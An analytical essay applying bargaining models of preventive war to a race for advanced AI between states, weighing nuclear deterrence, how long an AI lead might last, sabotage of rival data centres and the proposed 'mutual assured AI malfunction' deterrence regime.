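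A forecaster using the commitment-problem model could reasonably have placed Russia and Ukraine among the pairs of states most at risk of war, but could not have predicted when Russia would launch its full-scale invasion. NATO had promised Ukraine eventual membership in 2008, and Ukraine had been rebuilding its army since 2014. A forecaster relying on these developments could have predicted war in 2017 or 2019 as easily as in 2022.

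Western intelligence services did anticipate Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Quillette's *Deterrence After Ukraine* (2022), and President Biden published some of what they knew to try to prevent it. This fits Gartzke's argument, since he allowed that outsiders might predict a war if they knew what governments keep secret.

During the Russo-Ukraine war, *Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin* used bargaining models to predict that peace talks would probably fail. In August 2025, Small Wars Journal's *Exploring War Termination in the Russo-Ukraine War* reported that the war was continuing six months into President Trump's term, although he had promised to end it within 24 hours. This is only modest support for the models, because anyone who assumed that a long war would last a few more months would have made the same prediction.

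### Explaining, ranking and giving a probability

Bargaining models are most useful for explaining past wars when documents show what leaders expected before they decided to fight, as the Japanese conference records of 1941 do. The models can also help rule out an explanation, as when Powell argued that uncertainty about Hitler's aims could not by itself account for Britain's decision to fight. Ruling out one explanation does not prove that a power shift caused the war.

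Ranking situations by their risk of war takes less information than estimating the probability of war in each, because a forecaster only has to judge where the expected shift in power is larger or where war would be less damaging. The statistical studies offer some support for using the models this way, since they generally find more attacks, or more serious plans for them, when leaders had reason to expect a large loss of power. Burdette and Demelash (2025) make such a ranking in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one.

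Rankings of how dangerous countries are to attack can become outdated quickly. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro considered Iran a more dangerous target than Iraq had been and advised against attacking it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025, after its allies and air defences had weakened greatly. The model can account for this change, but a forecaster would have had to notice beforehand that war with Iran was becoming less dangerous.

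There is little evidence that bargaining models can reliably estimate the probability of war. Even with good estimates of every input, a forecaster would still have to decide how much to trust the model. Suppose it gives a 54 percent chance of war, and she would otherwise put the chance at 1 percent. If she thinks the model has a one in ten chance of describing how these leaders will decide, her overall estimate should be about 6 percent, rising to about 14 percent if she thinks that chance is one in four. She can't use the model to choose between one in ten and one in four, so she would need to know how often similar situations have led to war.

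A forecaster can still use the theory to decide what would change her estimate of the risk of war. News that a rival's weapon will arrive sooner matters much more if the weapon would greatly alter the balance of power. An offer of compensation matters if the declining side would receive it before power shifts. If she learns that leaders expect a quick victory with few losses, she should raise her estimate even if she is sure they are wrong.

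## Whether AI could shift power far enough and fast enough

AI could cause a preventive war in the way the theory describes only if a lead in the technology would change who would win a war, and would do so within a few years. Experts dispute both points, arguing mostly from physics, economics and military history because no state has yet fought a war with the kind of AI they have in mind.

### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

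*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI able to do AI research could fit a decade of AI development into one year. The result might be superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to have it might stay ahead for years or even indefinitely. Its lead could amount to *subnuclear dominance*, in which it outclasses its rivals in conflicts short of nuclear war, or a *strategic monopoly*, in which even nuclear weapons no longer protect those rivals.

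Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of a few years in superintelligence could become a lead of decades in military technology.

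The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power rather than occupy the country. Aschenbrenner therefore also needs to claim that superintelligence would overcome an opponent's nuclear forces. He thinks better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons on land, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Goldstein and Salib, in a 2025 commentary for LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, thought he could be right but were unsure.

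### Why nuclear weapons matter so much

Fearon rejects this claim in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually could not destroy an enemy's cities until it had defeated the enemy's army. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities even while it is losing on the battlefield, so its survival no longer depends on having the larger army or economy. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still cannot force it to stop developing nuclear weapons.

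Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country with a weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome. A lead in AI would therefore change the result of a nuclear crisis much less than a comparison of the two armies suggests.

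Nuclear weapons also raise the losses from war far above half the value of what is at stake. Once losses exceed half, the declining side has no reason to attack, even if its rival is about to become certain to win. This holds if the declining side sets the terms, or if the two sides start with even odds of winning and split the bargaining surplus equally.

However, this assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift, which believers in a strategic monopoly deny. Suppose two rivals have even odds today and war would destroy 60 percent of what is at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the declining side. If the rising side later became certain to win but war remained as destructive, it would get 0.40 by fighting, so it could demand that much and leave the declining side 0.60. But if AI also allowed the rising side to disarm its rival, war might destroy only 5 percent.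 The rising side could then demand 0.95, leaving the declining side 0.05, which is less than the 0.20 it could expect from fighting now. The declining side here has a reason to attack only if it expects the later war to destroy less than 20 percent.

The danger of war between nuclear powers therefore depends mainly on whether AI could prevent retaliation. The declining side would also have more reason to fight if the leader could dictate terms and keep the whole surplus. Fearon doubts that the leader could do this, because a nuclear-armed state can answer an extreme demand by raising the risk of nuclear war.

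### Could AI disarm a nuclear rival?

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time. If a country has 100 submarines, mobile launchers and other targets, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 37 percent. Even with a 99.9 percent chance for each target, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

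The attacker could not find out beforehand whether its plan would work. An air traffic control system can improve through daily use, but Fearon notes that a disarming strike happens once and depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. If an AI system produced a supposedly complete list of the locations of China's nuclear weapons, a US president would have to decide whether to risk American cities by relying on it.

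The other side would also respond. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could play recordings of submarine noise underwater, or keep missile submarines in a large lake where enemy vessels could not follow. If missile defences improved, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or deliver them by torpedo. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

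Submarines are hard to find now, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet ones at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. He cited an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Winter-Levy's co-author, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, accepted that very fast progress in AI could change that. A rival might then have no time for countermeasures.

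*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) gives a specific account of how countermeasures could fail, though it does not address Fearon's essay. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. The country leading in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid today's prices for every new silo or submarine. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a successful strike from millions to tens of thousands, which in the bargaining model would lower the cost of a later war.

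His figures leave some doubt about the tenfold saving. Research and administration made up about half of spending at one rocket company he examined and about 70 percent at another, and production made up the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. This may be possible, since the prices of components include engineering work too. Pimpale's example is a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

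Missile defence might need more than a tenfold cut in cost. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a tenfold cut would only make their prices equal. His hypothetical $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut.

Orbiting interceptors are also inefficient, because most are too far away when a missile is launched. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, it would take more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean missile. At that ratio, 50,000 interceptors could stop only about 31 missiles launched together from one area. The post suggests that a partial defence could still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

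The same author doubts that the United States could disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and would use any delay to strengthen its forces. Nuclear states without advanced AI would be more vulnerable in the long run, since they would be less able to use a delay this way. How far power shifts therefore depends on the gap in AI capability between two countries, and even a very capable system would change the balance little if both had one.

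### Wars over smaller stakes

Nuclear weapons deter threats to a country's survival better than they deter the seizure of a disputed island. Fearon accepts that the first state to use advanced AI in battle might seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

In such a conflict, a smaller shift in power could cause war. If the fighting would destroy 10 percent of what is at stake, the threshold for very patient states is a shift of 0.11. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the war will escalate and destroy everything at stake, the expected loss rises to 19 percent and the threshold to about 0.23.

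But AI might not help the attacker. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. Uncertainty about hidden cyberattacks could also make both sides less confident that a complicated operation would work.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that each side has answered the other's drones in Ukraine with new defences, such as jamming systems and nets. He adds that even a superb strategist has to gamble. The German attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but the French and British could have surrounded the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. A better AI system might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

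Weisiger also expects armies to gain many of the benefits of faster decisions well before AI matches people across most tasks. A country with slightly older models might therefore be only slightly weaker on the battlefield. The gap would be much larger against an army that was already unprepared for modern war, but the country leading in AI would probably have beaten that army anyway.

### How long a lead in AI might last

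A country has to stay ahead long enough to use its lead. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Seven months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated its own development, which depends on how much of the research it could do. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, each advance would take three quarters as long, so progress would be only a third faster. The table gives the speedup for larger shares.

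| Share of research work that AI does instantly | Speed of progress | Progress in seven months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times as fast | 9 months |
| 50% | 2 times as fast | 14 months |
| 75% | 4 times as fast | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 10 times as fast | 5.8 years |
| 97% | 33 times as fast | 19 years |

The real gain in speed from automating any given share of the work would probably be smaller, because AI systems also take time and experiments have to wait for computing power. AI can therefore do a large share of the work and make only a modest difference to speed until it does nearly all of it.

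The tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would require AI to do at least 90 percent of the research. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, and a two-year lead would equal 20 years, about the same as Iraq's disadvantage in 1991. But this is progress in AI, and military technology might not advance as quickly.

A rival on the same path would still reach each stage only seven months later, so it would catch up once progress slowed. The lead would grow if the rival had fewer chips. For example, if the leader made a decade's worth of progress in 12 months and the rival started seven months later at half the speed, the rival would finish in month 31, 19 months after the leader. If the rival stole the leader's models, as Aschenbrenner fears China could, most of this gap would disappear. Patell and Guest think a small American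 lead might compound, but that rivals might expect it to be temporary.

A temporary lead gives the leader's rival much less reason to fight than a lasting one. Suppose two countries normally have even odds of winning a war, war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, and the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.9 for only seven months. If the rival sets the terms and has a discount factor of 0.95, it would lose the equivalent of about 0.2 years of full control by making concessions during those months, and about 4 years by fighting a war to avoid them. The lead becomes a serious reason for war only if the leader could use those months to gain a permanent advantage, for instance by destroying its rival's weapons or AI industry.

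### From better models to more power

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage and Karl Mueller gave very different timetables in 2025. Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and noted that companies' decisions were already changing who was ahead within weeks or months. Mueller did not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s, and assumed that countries would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely into their economies and armed forces. The timetables differ partly because Brundage was forecasting AI's capabilities, while Mueller was also estimating how long institutions would take to use them.

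If AI produced a very good design for a drone swarm, a country would still have to build factories, find suppliers, train people and change its tactics. Fearon argues that each stage involves many small decisions, often by people with conflicting interests, and that a better design does not resolve those conflicts. The largest military gains may therefore go to the country that reorganises its defence industry best, even if another country has better AI models. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach artificial general intelligence first if they expect China to use it better.

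Even a sudden advance in AI would probably take several years to produce new forces on the scale of today's large military projects. The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile defence system would take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats as optimistic. Pimpale reports that the first satellite of a planned American radar network will not launch until 2028.

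Aschenbrenner expects robots to shorten the delay by building more factories, and thinks economic growth might reach tens of percent a year. But a short head start would not make a country's economy much larger than an equal rival's. At 30 percent growth a year, a seven-month head start would make it about 17 percent larger, while a three-year head start would make it more than twice as large.

Cyberattacks could change the balance faster because they need no new factories. Fearon accepts that a country able to disable its opponent's military networks while protecting its own might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly. Weisiger considers cyber conflict the area where advanced AI is most likely to outperform people, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, since AI has no reliable way into systems disconnected from outside networks. Russia's cyberattacks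 have not disabled Ukraine. A country would also have to follow a successful cyberattack with physical force before its opponent restored the damaged systems.

### A plausible range

Nobody has measured how much AI would change a country's chance of winning a war. The table gives rough judgements, based on the arguments above, for two advanced military powers that start with about even odds.

| Type of war | Possible rise in the leader's chance of winning | Time the shift might take |
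|---|---|---|
| War for the survival of a nuclear state that can still retaliate | 0 to 0.05 | Any length of time |
| The same war after AI has made a disarming strike reliable | 0.3 to 0.5 | About ten years, with a lead of several years |
| Conventional war over limited stakes | 0.05 to 0.3 | Three to ten years |
| Limited war that begins with an AI-enabled cyberattack | 0 to 0.2 | Months, with an advantage that probably fades |

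A reliable disarming strike is the least likely of these, because the leading state would have to stay far ahead for years while its rival tried to protect its weapons. A seven-month lead would almost certainly be too short unless AI enormously sped up both research and military production.

An AI lead could more plausibly cause a preventive war if that war were conventional and limited, but only near the upper end of the range. Suppose AI would raise the leading side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and the declining side sets the terms and has a discount factor of 0.95. If war would destroy 10 percent of the stakes, the shift makes war unavoidable when it takes less than about 5.3 years. If there is also a one in ten chance that the war would escalate and destroy everything at stake, the expected loss rises to 19 percent and the limit falls to about 1.7 years. A five-year shift could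 therefore lead to war if leaders expected the war to stay limited, but they should avoid it if they saw that risk of escalation.

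## Whether a rival would see an AI-driven shift coming and could stop it by force

A shift in power can cause a preventive war only if the declining side expects it in time and believes that an attack would stop or delay it. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI than with a nuclear programme. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show how capable the AI inside it is, and bombing the building does not destroy what its owners have learned.

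### What would affect the decision

Burdette and Demelash treat the question as political. They assume that AI keeps progressing rapidly towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and ask whether this progress would tempt governments to start a war. Clark (2025) quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. They are the characteristics of the expected shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how sure leaders are that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

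The basic bargaining model covers most of this question, but it leaves out the chance that an attack meant to stop the shift would fail. With AI, that chance may matter as much as the size of the shift.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the pressure to attack would be strongest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expected the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

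The study analyzes three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

### Why keeping a monopoly might be more dangerous

A difference in certainty could explain this ranking. Suppose AGI would raise the leading country's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8 until its rival caught up. Suppose also that the war would stay limited and destroy 20 percent of the stakes, that both countries are very patient, and that whichever country expects to lose power sets the terms.

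Before AGI exists, the lagging country must rely on forecasts. If it puts the chance of the shift at 50 percent, it expects a shift of 0.15, below the 0.25 threshold for attacking. It would attack only if it thought the shift was at least 83 percent likely.

Once the leader has AGI, it knows what the technology can do and may be almost certain that its rival will soon have it too. If so, it expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.3, which gives it a reason to fight while it is ahead. Its AI might also let it attack with fewer resources or a better chance of success.

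The American nuclear monopoly suggests some caution here, since the United States knew that it would end and still did not attack.

### Whether leaders would believe in the shift

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that the speed and effects of AGI matter less for deterrence than what leaders believe about them. He lists four things that enthusiasts say AGI could provide: attacks that no other state could withstand, defences against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A false belief in even one of these could lead to an attack.

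But leaders may also fail to believe in a real danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical and they have no experience of it. Rendall et al. also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

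Some of Rendall and colleagues' own evidence points the other way. They quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and note that in 2024 an American government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. But a leader can say such things about economic competition without thinking AI will make a rival unbeatable in war. They also find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which suggests its leaders do not expect to lose everything if they come second.

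Mueller also suggests that China might not feel threatened because its leaders might doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. They might also prefer to copy American advances, in which case an attack would interrupt the research they were hoping to steal.

Exercises offer some evidence on how people would react if they did take AGI seriously. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first country to develop it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to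 stop the leader. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

These results fit Mueller's argument, but they are weak evidence about how often real leaders would attack, because nobody dies when a player orders a strike. The exercises also assume from the start that powerful AI is possible, so they skip the stage at which a real government might dismiss the idea.

### How much a rival could find out

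A government that took the danger seriously would still need to know when to act. It could estimate the size of its rival's data centres from satellite images, but it would struggle to learn which programs were running there, especially if companies kept their best models for internal use. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that the available tests of its abilities are imprecise. A well-placed spy might learn more than satellites could.

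Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. It then receives an intelligence report of a kind it would get 80 percent of the time if this were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Its estimate rises to 50 percent, still below the 62.5 percent that justified an attack in the earlier example of a possible new weapon. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 80 percent.

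A government that began with an estimate of 1 percent would need four such reports to pass the same threshold. If one arrives every three months, the more worried government is ready to attack after six months and the sceptical one after a year, by which time a very fast shift might be over.

Uncertainty can also affect how leaders respond to the same estimate. In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller argues that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The nuclear cases somewhat support the second possibility, since governments usually waited even when they thought a rival was close to having a weapon.

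People who think the risk of war is high reply that superintelligence would be worse than a rival's first nuclear bomb, because a decisive strategic advantage would leave other countries entirely dependent on the leading country's goodwill.

Rendall and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think states might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, particularly if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over bombing the Soviet missiles. He had photographs of the missiles and a few days to decide, and a government watching a rival's AI project might not have such clear evidence or that much time.

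### What an attack could destroy

Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination or threats. How long an attack could delay the project depends on which of these targets would be hardest to replace.

*Data centres* are large and fragile. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The company advised customers to move their work to other regions. The damage shows that a country does not need advanced weapons to disable a data centre. But these were commercial facilities in a war that had already begun, so the strikes are not an example of an attack meant to stop a rival's AI.

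Destroying a few sites might achieve little if the project could use others. Suppose it has six months of work left, spread evenly over many data centres. If an attacker destroys 30 percent of them, the remaining work would take about 8.6 months. To delay the project by a year, the attacker would have to destroy two thirds of them. The government could shorten the delay by taking over other companies' computers. A project that depended on a single site would be much more vulnerable.

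Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Mueller points out that a country has to pay for these defences in advance and that they may slow its own progress. Protecting only some targets may not help much, because the attacker can strike the others.

Chips are harder to replace than buildings. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a war there could cut off new supplies for years. But it would not affect chips already installed elsewhere, and it would hurt an attacker that relied on the same factories. In the AI race game, interruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it.

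*Model weights*, the numbers that an AI system learns during training, are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so an attacker could never be sure of having destroyed every copy. But it could destroy the chips needed to run the model at a large scale, which would limit how much research or military planning the model could do.

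A country that is behind may find it more useful to steal the leading country's model weights than to destroy them. A stolen copy narrows the gap, and the owner may not notice the theft. Espionage could therefore reduce the pressure for war, although the leading country might have more reason to attack first if it feared losing its advantage this way.

*Staff* are the most exposed target, since an assassin can reach them without getting into a data centre. Killing a few senior researchers would probably delay AI less than Israel's killing of nuclear scientists delayed Iran's programme, because rival companies employ many people who understand much the same methods.

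An attack is therefore unlikely to stop the shift permanently unless the attacker also defeats and occupies the other country, which is hardly possible if that country has nuclear weapons. An attack could more plausibly delay the shift.

### How much risk a delay is worth

In this version of the earlier example, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 will soon lose all but 44 percent of its territory to a rival with AI. An attack would delay the AI but might escalate into a war in which the attacker loses everything. The table shows the highest risk of escalation at which attacking still makes sense, for a government that is certain AI will shift power and for one that thinks there is a 20 percent chance it will.

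| Delay from the attack | Government certain of the shift | Government that sees a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 years | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5 years | 22% | 2.8% |
| Permanent | 56% | 11% |

A government that doubts the shift is coming should accept far less risk of nuclear war to prevent it, because it expects to keep more if it does nothing. Nobody knows how likely a missile strike on American or Chinese data centres would be to start a nuclear war. If the risk were 3 percent, a government would have to be about 70 percent sure of the shift before a strike that delayed it by one year was worth the risk.

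These figures are based on the assumption that a delay only postpones an unavoidable loss. But a follower that is only seven months behind might use a seven-month delay to catch up, and the shift would then never happen. For that country, a short delay could be worth as much as a permanent one, so it could rationally accept a much larger risk. It would have to keep its own project running, however, and the leader could strike back at its data centres, in which case both would lose time.

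A monopoly is hard to keep by force for the same reason. A leader that delays its rival by a year must be ready to attack again a year later, unless it has used the time to gain an advantage that the rival cannot overcome.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under the arrangement they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think such projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so a bid for dominance would seem pointless from the start. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack if both would be destroyed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine the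 proposal and that analogy in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

The argument resembles Debs and Monteiro's finding that a state will not start a weapons programme if it expects its rival to see the programme and attack. In their model, however, the programme has only a military use. A company that builds more capable AI can sell it, so it has a reason to continue even if its government gains no military advantage. To stop the work, sabotage would have to make the whole effort unprofitable or lead the government to restrain its own companies.

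*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, separates the argument into premises. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects a smaller loss, it has little reason to risk sabotaging American projects. The paper also treats the United States as a single decision-maker, although private companies make many of the important choices. It justifies this simplification by arguing that the government would probably become more involved once the sabotage began.

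Mazarr objects that a sabotage campaign might have to hit hundreds of targets using unreliable intelligence. He also sees no clear point at which a state should attack. A nuclear power retaliates after an event everyone can recognise, but a state following MAIM would have to attack because of what a project might become. It might wait too long for unmistakable evidence, or act early and attack an ordinary commercial project. Mazarr thinks such threats would make relations between the great powers less stable.

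His objection about the number of targets is strongest against an attempt to stop AI progress across a whole country. Disrupting one large training run would be easier, and that might be enough for the follower in the earlier example. The lack of a clear threshold is harder to answer, because two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a project was a bid for dominance.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that both sides tend to end up sabotaging each other and that pre-emptive strikes add instability. When the model also includes dangers shared by both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue goals nobody intended, cooperation to limit the spread of the technology becomes possible. Results like these depend on the payoffs the modeller assigns to each outcome, and no government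 has yet had to reveal how it values those outcomes.

### Sabotage instead of war

Sabotage gives a declining state an alternative to accepting the shift or starting a war. In the territorial example, a cyberattack that delayed the rival's AI by three months would be worth about 0.14 years of full control of the territory to a government certain of the shift. The attack would make sense if the risk of disastrous escalation were below about 1.6 percent.

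A government might have to repeat the attack every few months as its rival repaired the damage and improved its security. Twenty attacks over five years, each with a 1 percent risk of escalation, carry a combined risk of about 18 percent. This is close to the 22 percent risk that the government would accept for a single attack that delayed its rival by five years. Sabotage may therefore postpone a war without making it much less likely in the end.

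Attacks that risk little are also difficult to deter. Mueller notes that making an attack less likely to succeed discourages it only if the attacker loses something by trying, and a cyberattacker may lose very little. Unlike an invader, a hacker risks no troops. Threatening retaliation also works poorly if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. Secret sabotage likewise does little to support MAIM, which requires the rival to know in advance that its project will fail and why.

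AI projects can fail because of faulty code or broken equipment, and a government that expected sabotage might also blame its rival for such an accident and retaliate. Rendall and colleagues warn that if sabotage stayed secret, a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, and the country with the hidden advantage could not prove it without helping its opponent repair the damage.

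## Whether a very fast shift could lower the risk of war

In most bargaining models, a faster power shift makes war more likely because the declining side has less time to collect concessions. Some writers on AI expect the opposite when the shift is extremely fast. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that war would probably become less likely if one country's AI improved itself so quickly that no rival could keep up.

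### A shift that ends before the rival can respond

A declining state's *reaction time* is how long it needs to recognise the shift, decide to attack and prepare its forces. If the state has no warning and power shifts faster than it can react, its rival will already be much stronger by the time the state is ready, so attacking will make little sense. Once the shift ends, some division of the territory is again better for both sides than war.

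IAPS applies similar reasoning to China. If American AI advanced too fast, China might not notice in time, and if it advanced too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. The article estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power. If China expects this, the article estimates a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months. That figure covers actions from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so it is not an estimate of the risk of war.

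Reaction times vary widely. Netanyahu said he ordered preparations for the attack on Iran about seven months before it began, while a country with hackers already inside a rival's networks might need only days. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It argues that war is likely if the declining state plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, but not if it plans to wear its enemy down. An army that can win quickly can wait longer before attacking, but it can also expect smaller losses, so this evidence does not separate the effect of reaction time from the effect of expected losses.

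### Why the danger may peak in the middle

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning grows steadily from 0.3 to 0.9. War would destroy 20 percent of the territory's value, both states have an annual discount factor of 0.95, and the declining side sets the terms. The declining side has no warning of the shift and cannot attack until 12 months after it begins. The table shows what that side can then expect per year, as a share of the territory.

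| Length of the shift | Rising side's chance after 12 months | Attack | Peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Peace |
| 3 years | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | War |
| 30 years | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.74 | Peace |

The six-month shift is over before the declining side can attack. In the three-year case, the declining side still has even odds of winning when it can first attack, but most of the shift is yet to come. The 30-year shift has hardly begun by then, and the declining side can expect decades of concessions.

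If the declining side could attack at once, any shift lasting less than about 9.6 years would cause war. If it needed 12 months to react, only shifts lasting between about two and eight years would cause war.

An outsider may not know the reaction time. If it is equally likely to be anything up to 24 months, the chance of war first rises and then falls as the shift gets faster. The chance is zero for a shift that takes 30 years, 23 percent for nine years, 89 percent for five years, 70 percent for three years and 14 percent for six months.

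This pattern depends on several assumptions besides the lack of warning. If the rising side's chance of winning grew only to 0.7, war would not occur at any speed with a 12-month reaction time. If both states had a discount factor of 0.99, the 30-year shift would cause war too, which agrees with Krainin's finding that slow but persistent shifts can be dangerous. The example also assumes that the declining side cannot react faster in an emergency and that the balance of power stops changing when the shift ends.

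### Attacking before the shift begins

A state that expects a sudden jump in its rival's power may attack before the jump starts. Suppose the declining side in the example has its forces ready and suspects that a six-month shift is coming. It cannot respond in time once the shift begins, so it does better to attack now if it thinks the shift is more than about 43 percent likely.

If the declining side expects a three-year shift instead, it can wait to see whether the shift begins and still attack 12 months later. Attacking now is better only if it thinks the shift is more than about 61 percent likely. The very fast shift therefore carries a lower risk of war once it has started but a higher risk beforehand, because the declining side has to act on weaker evidence.

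Brundage similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a government might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information if it believed a rival was close to building AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. He thinks the strategic situation could change as quickly as the lead already changes hands among AI companies. But armies take longer to change than a company's lead, which can disappear overnight when a rival releases a better model.

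### Fewer years in which war can start

A shorter transition also leaves fewer years in which war could break out. If the chance of war were the same every year, a three-year transition would be much safer than a 30-year one.

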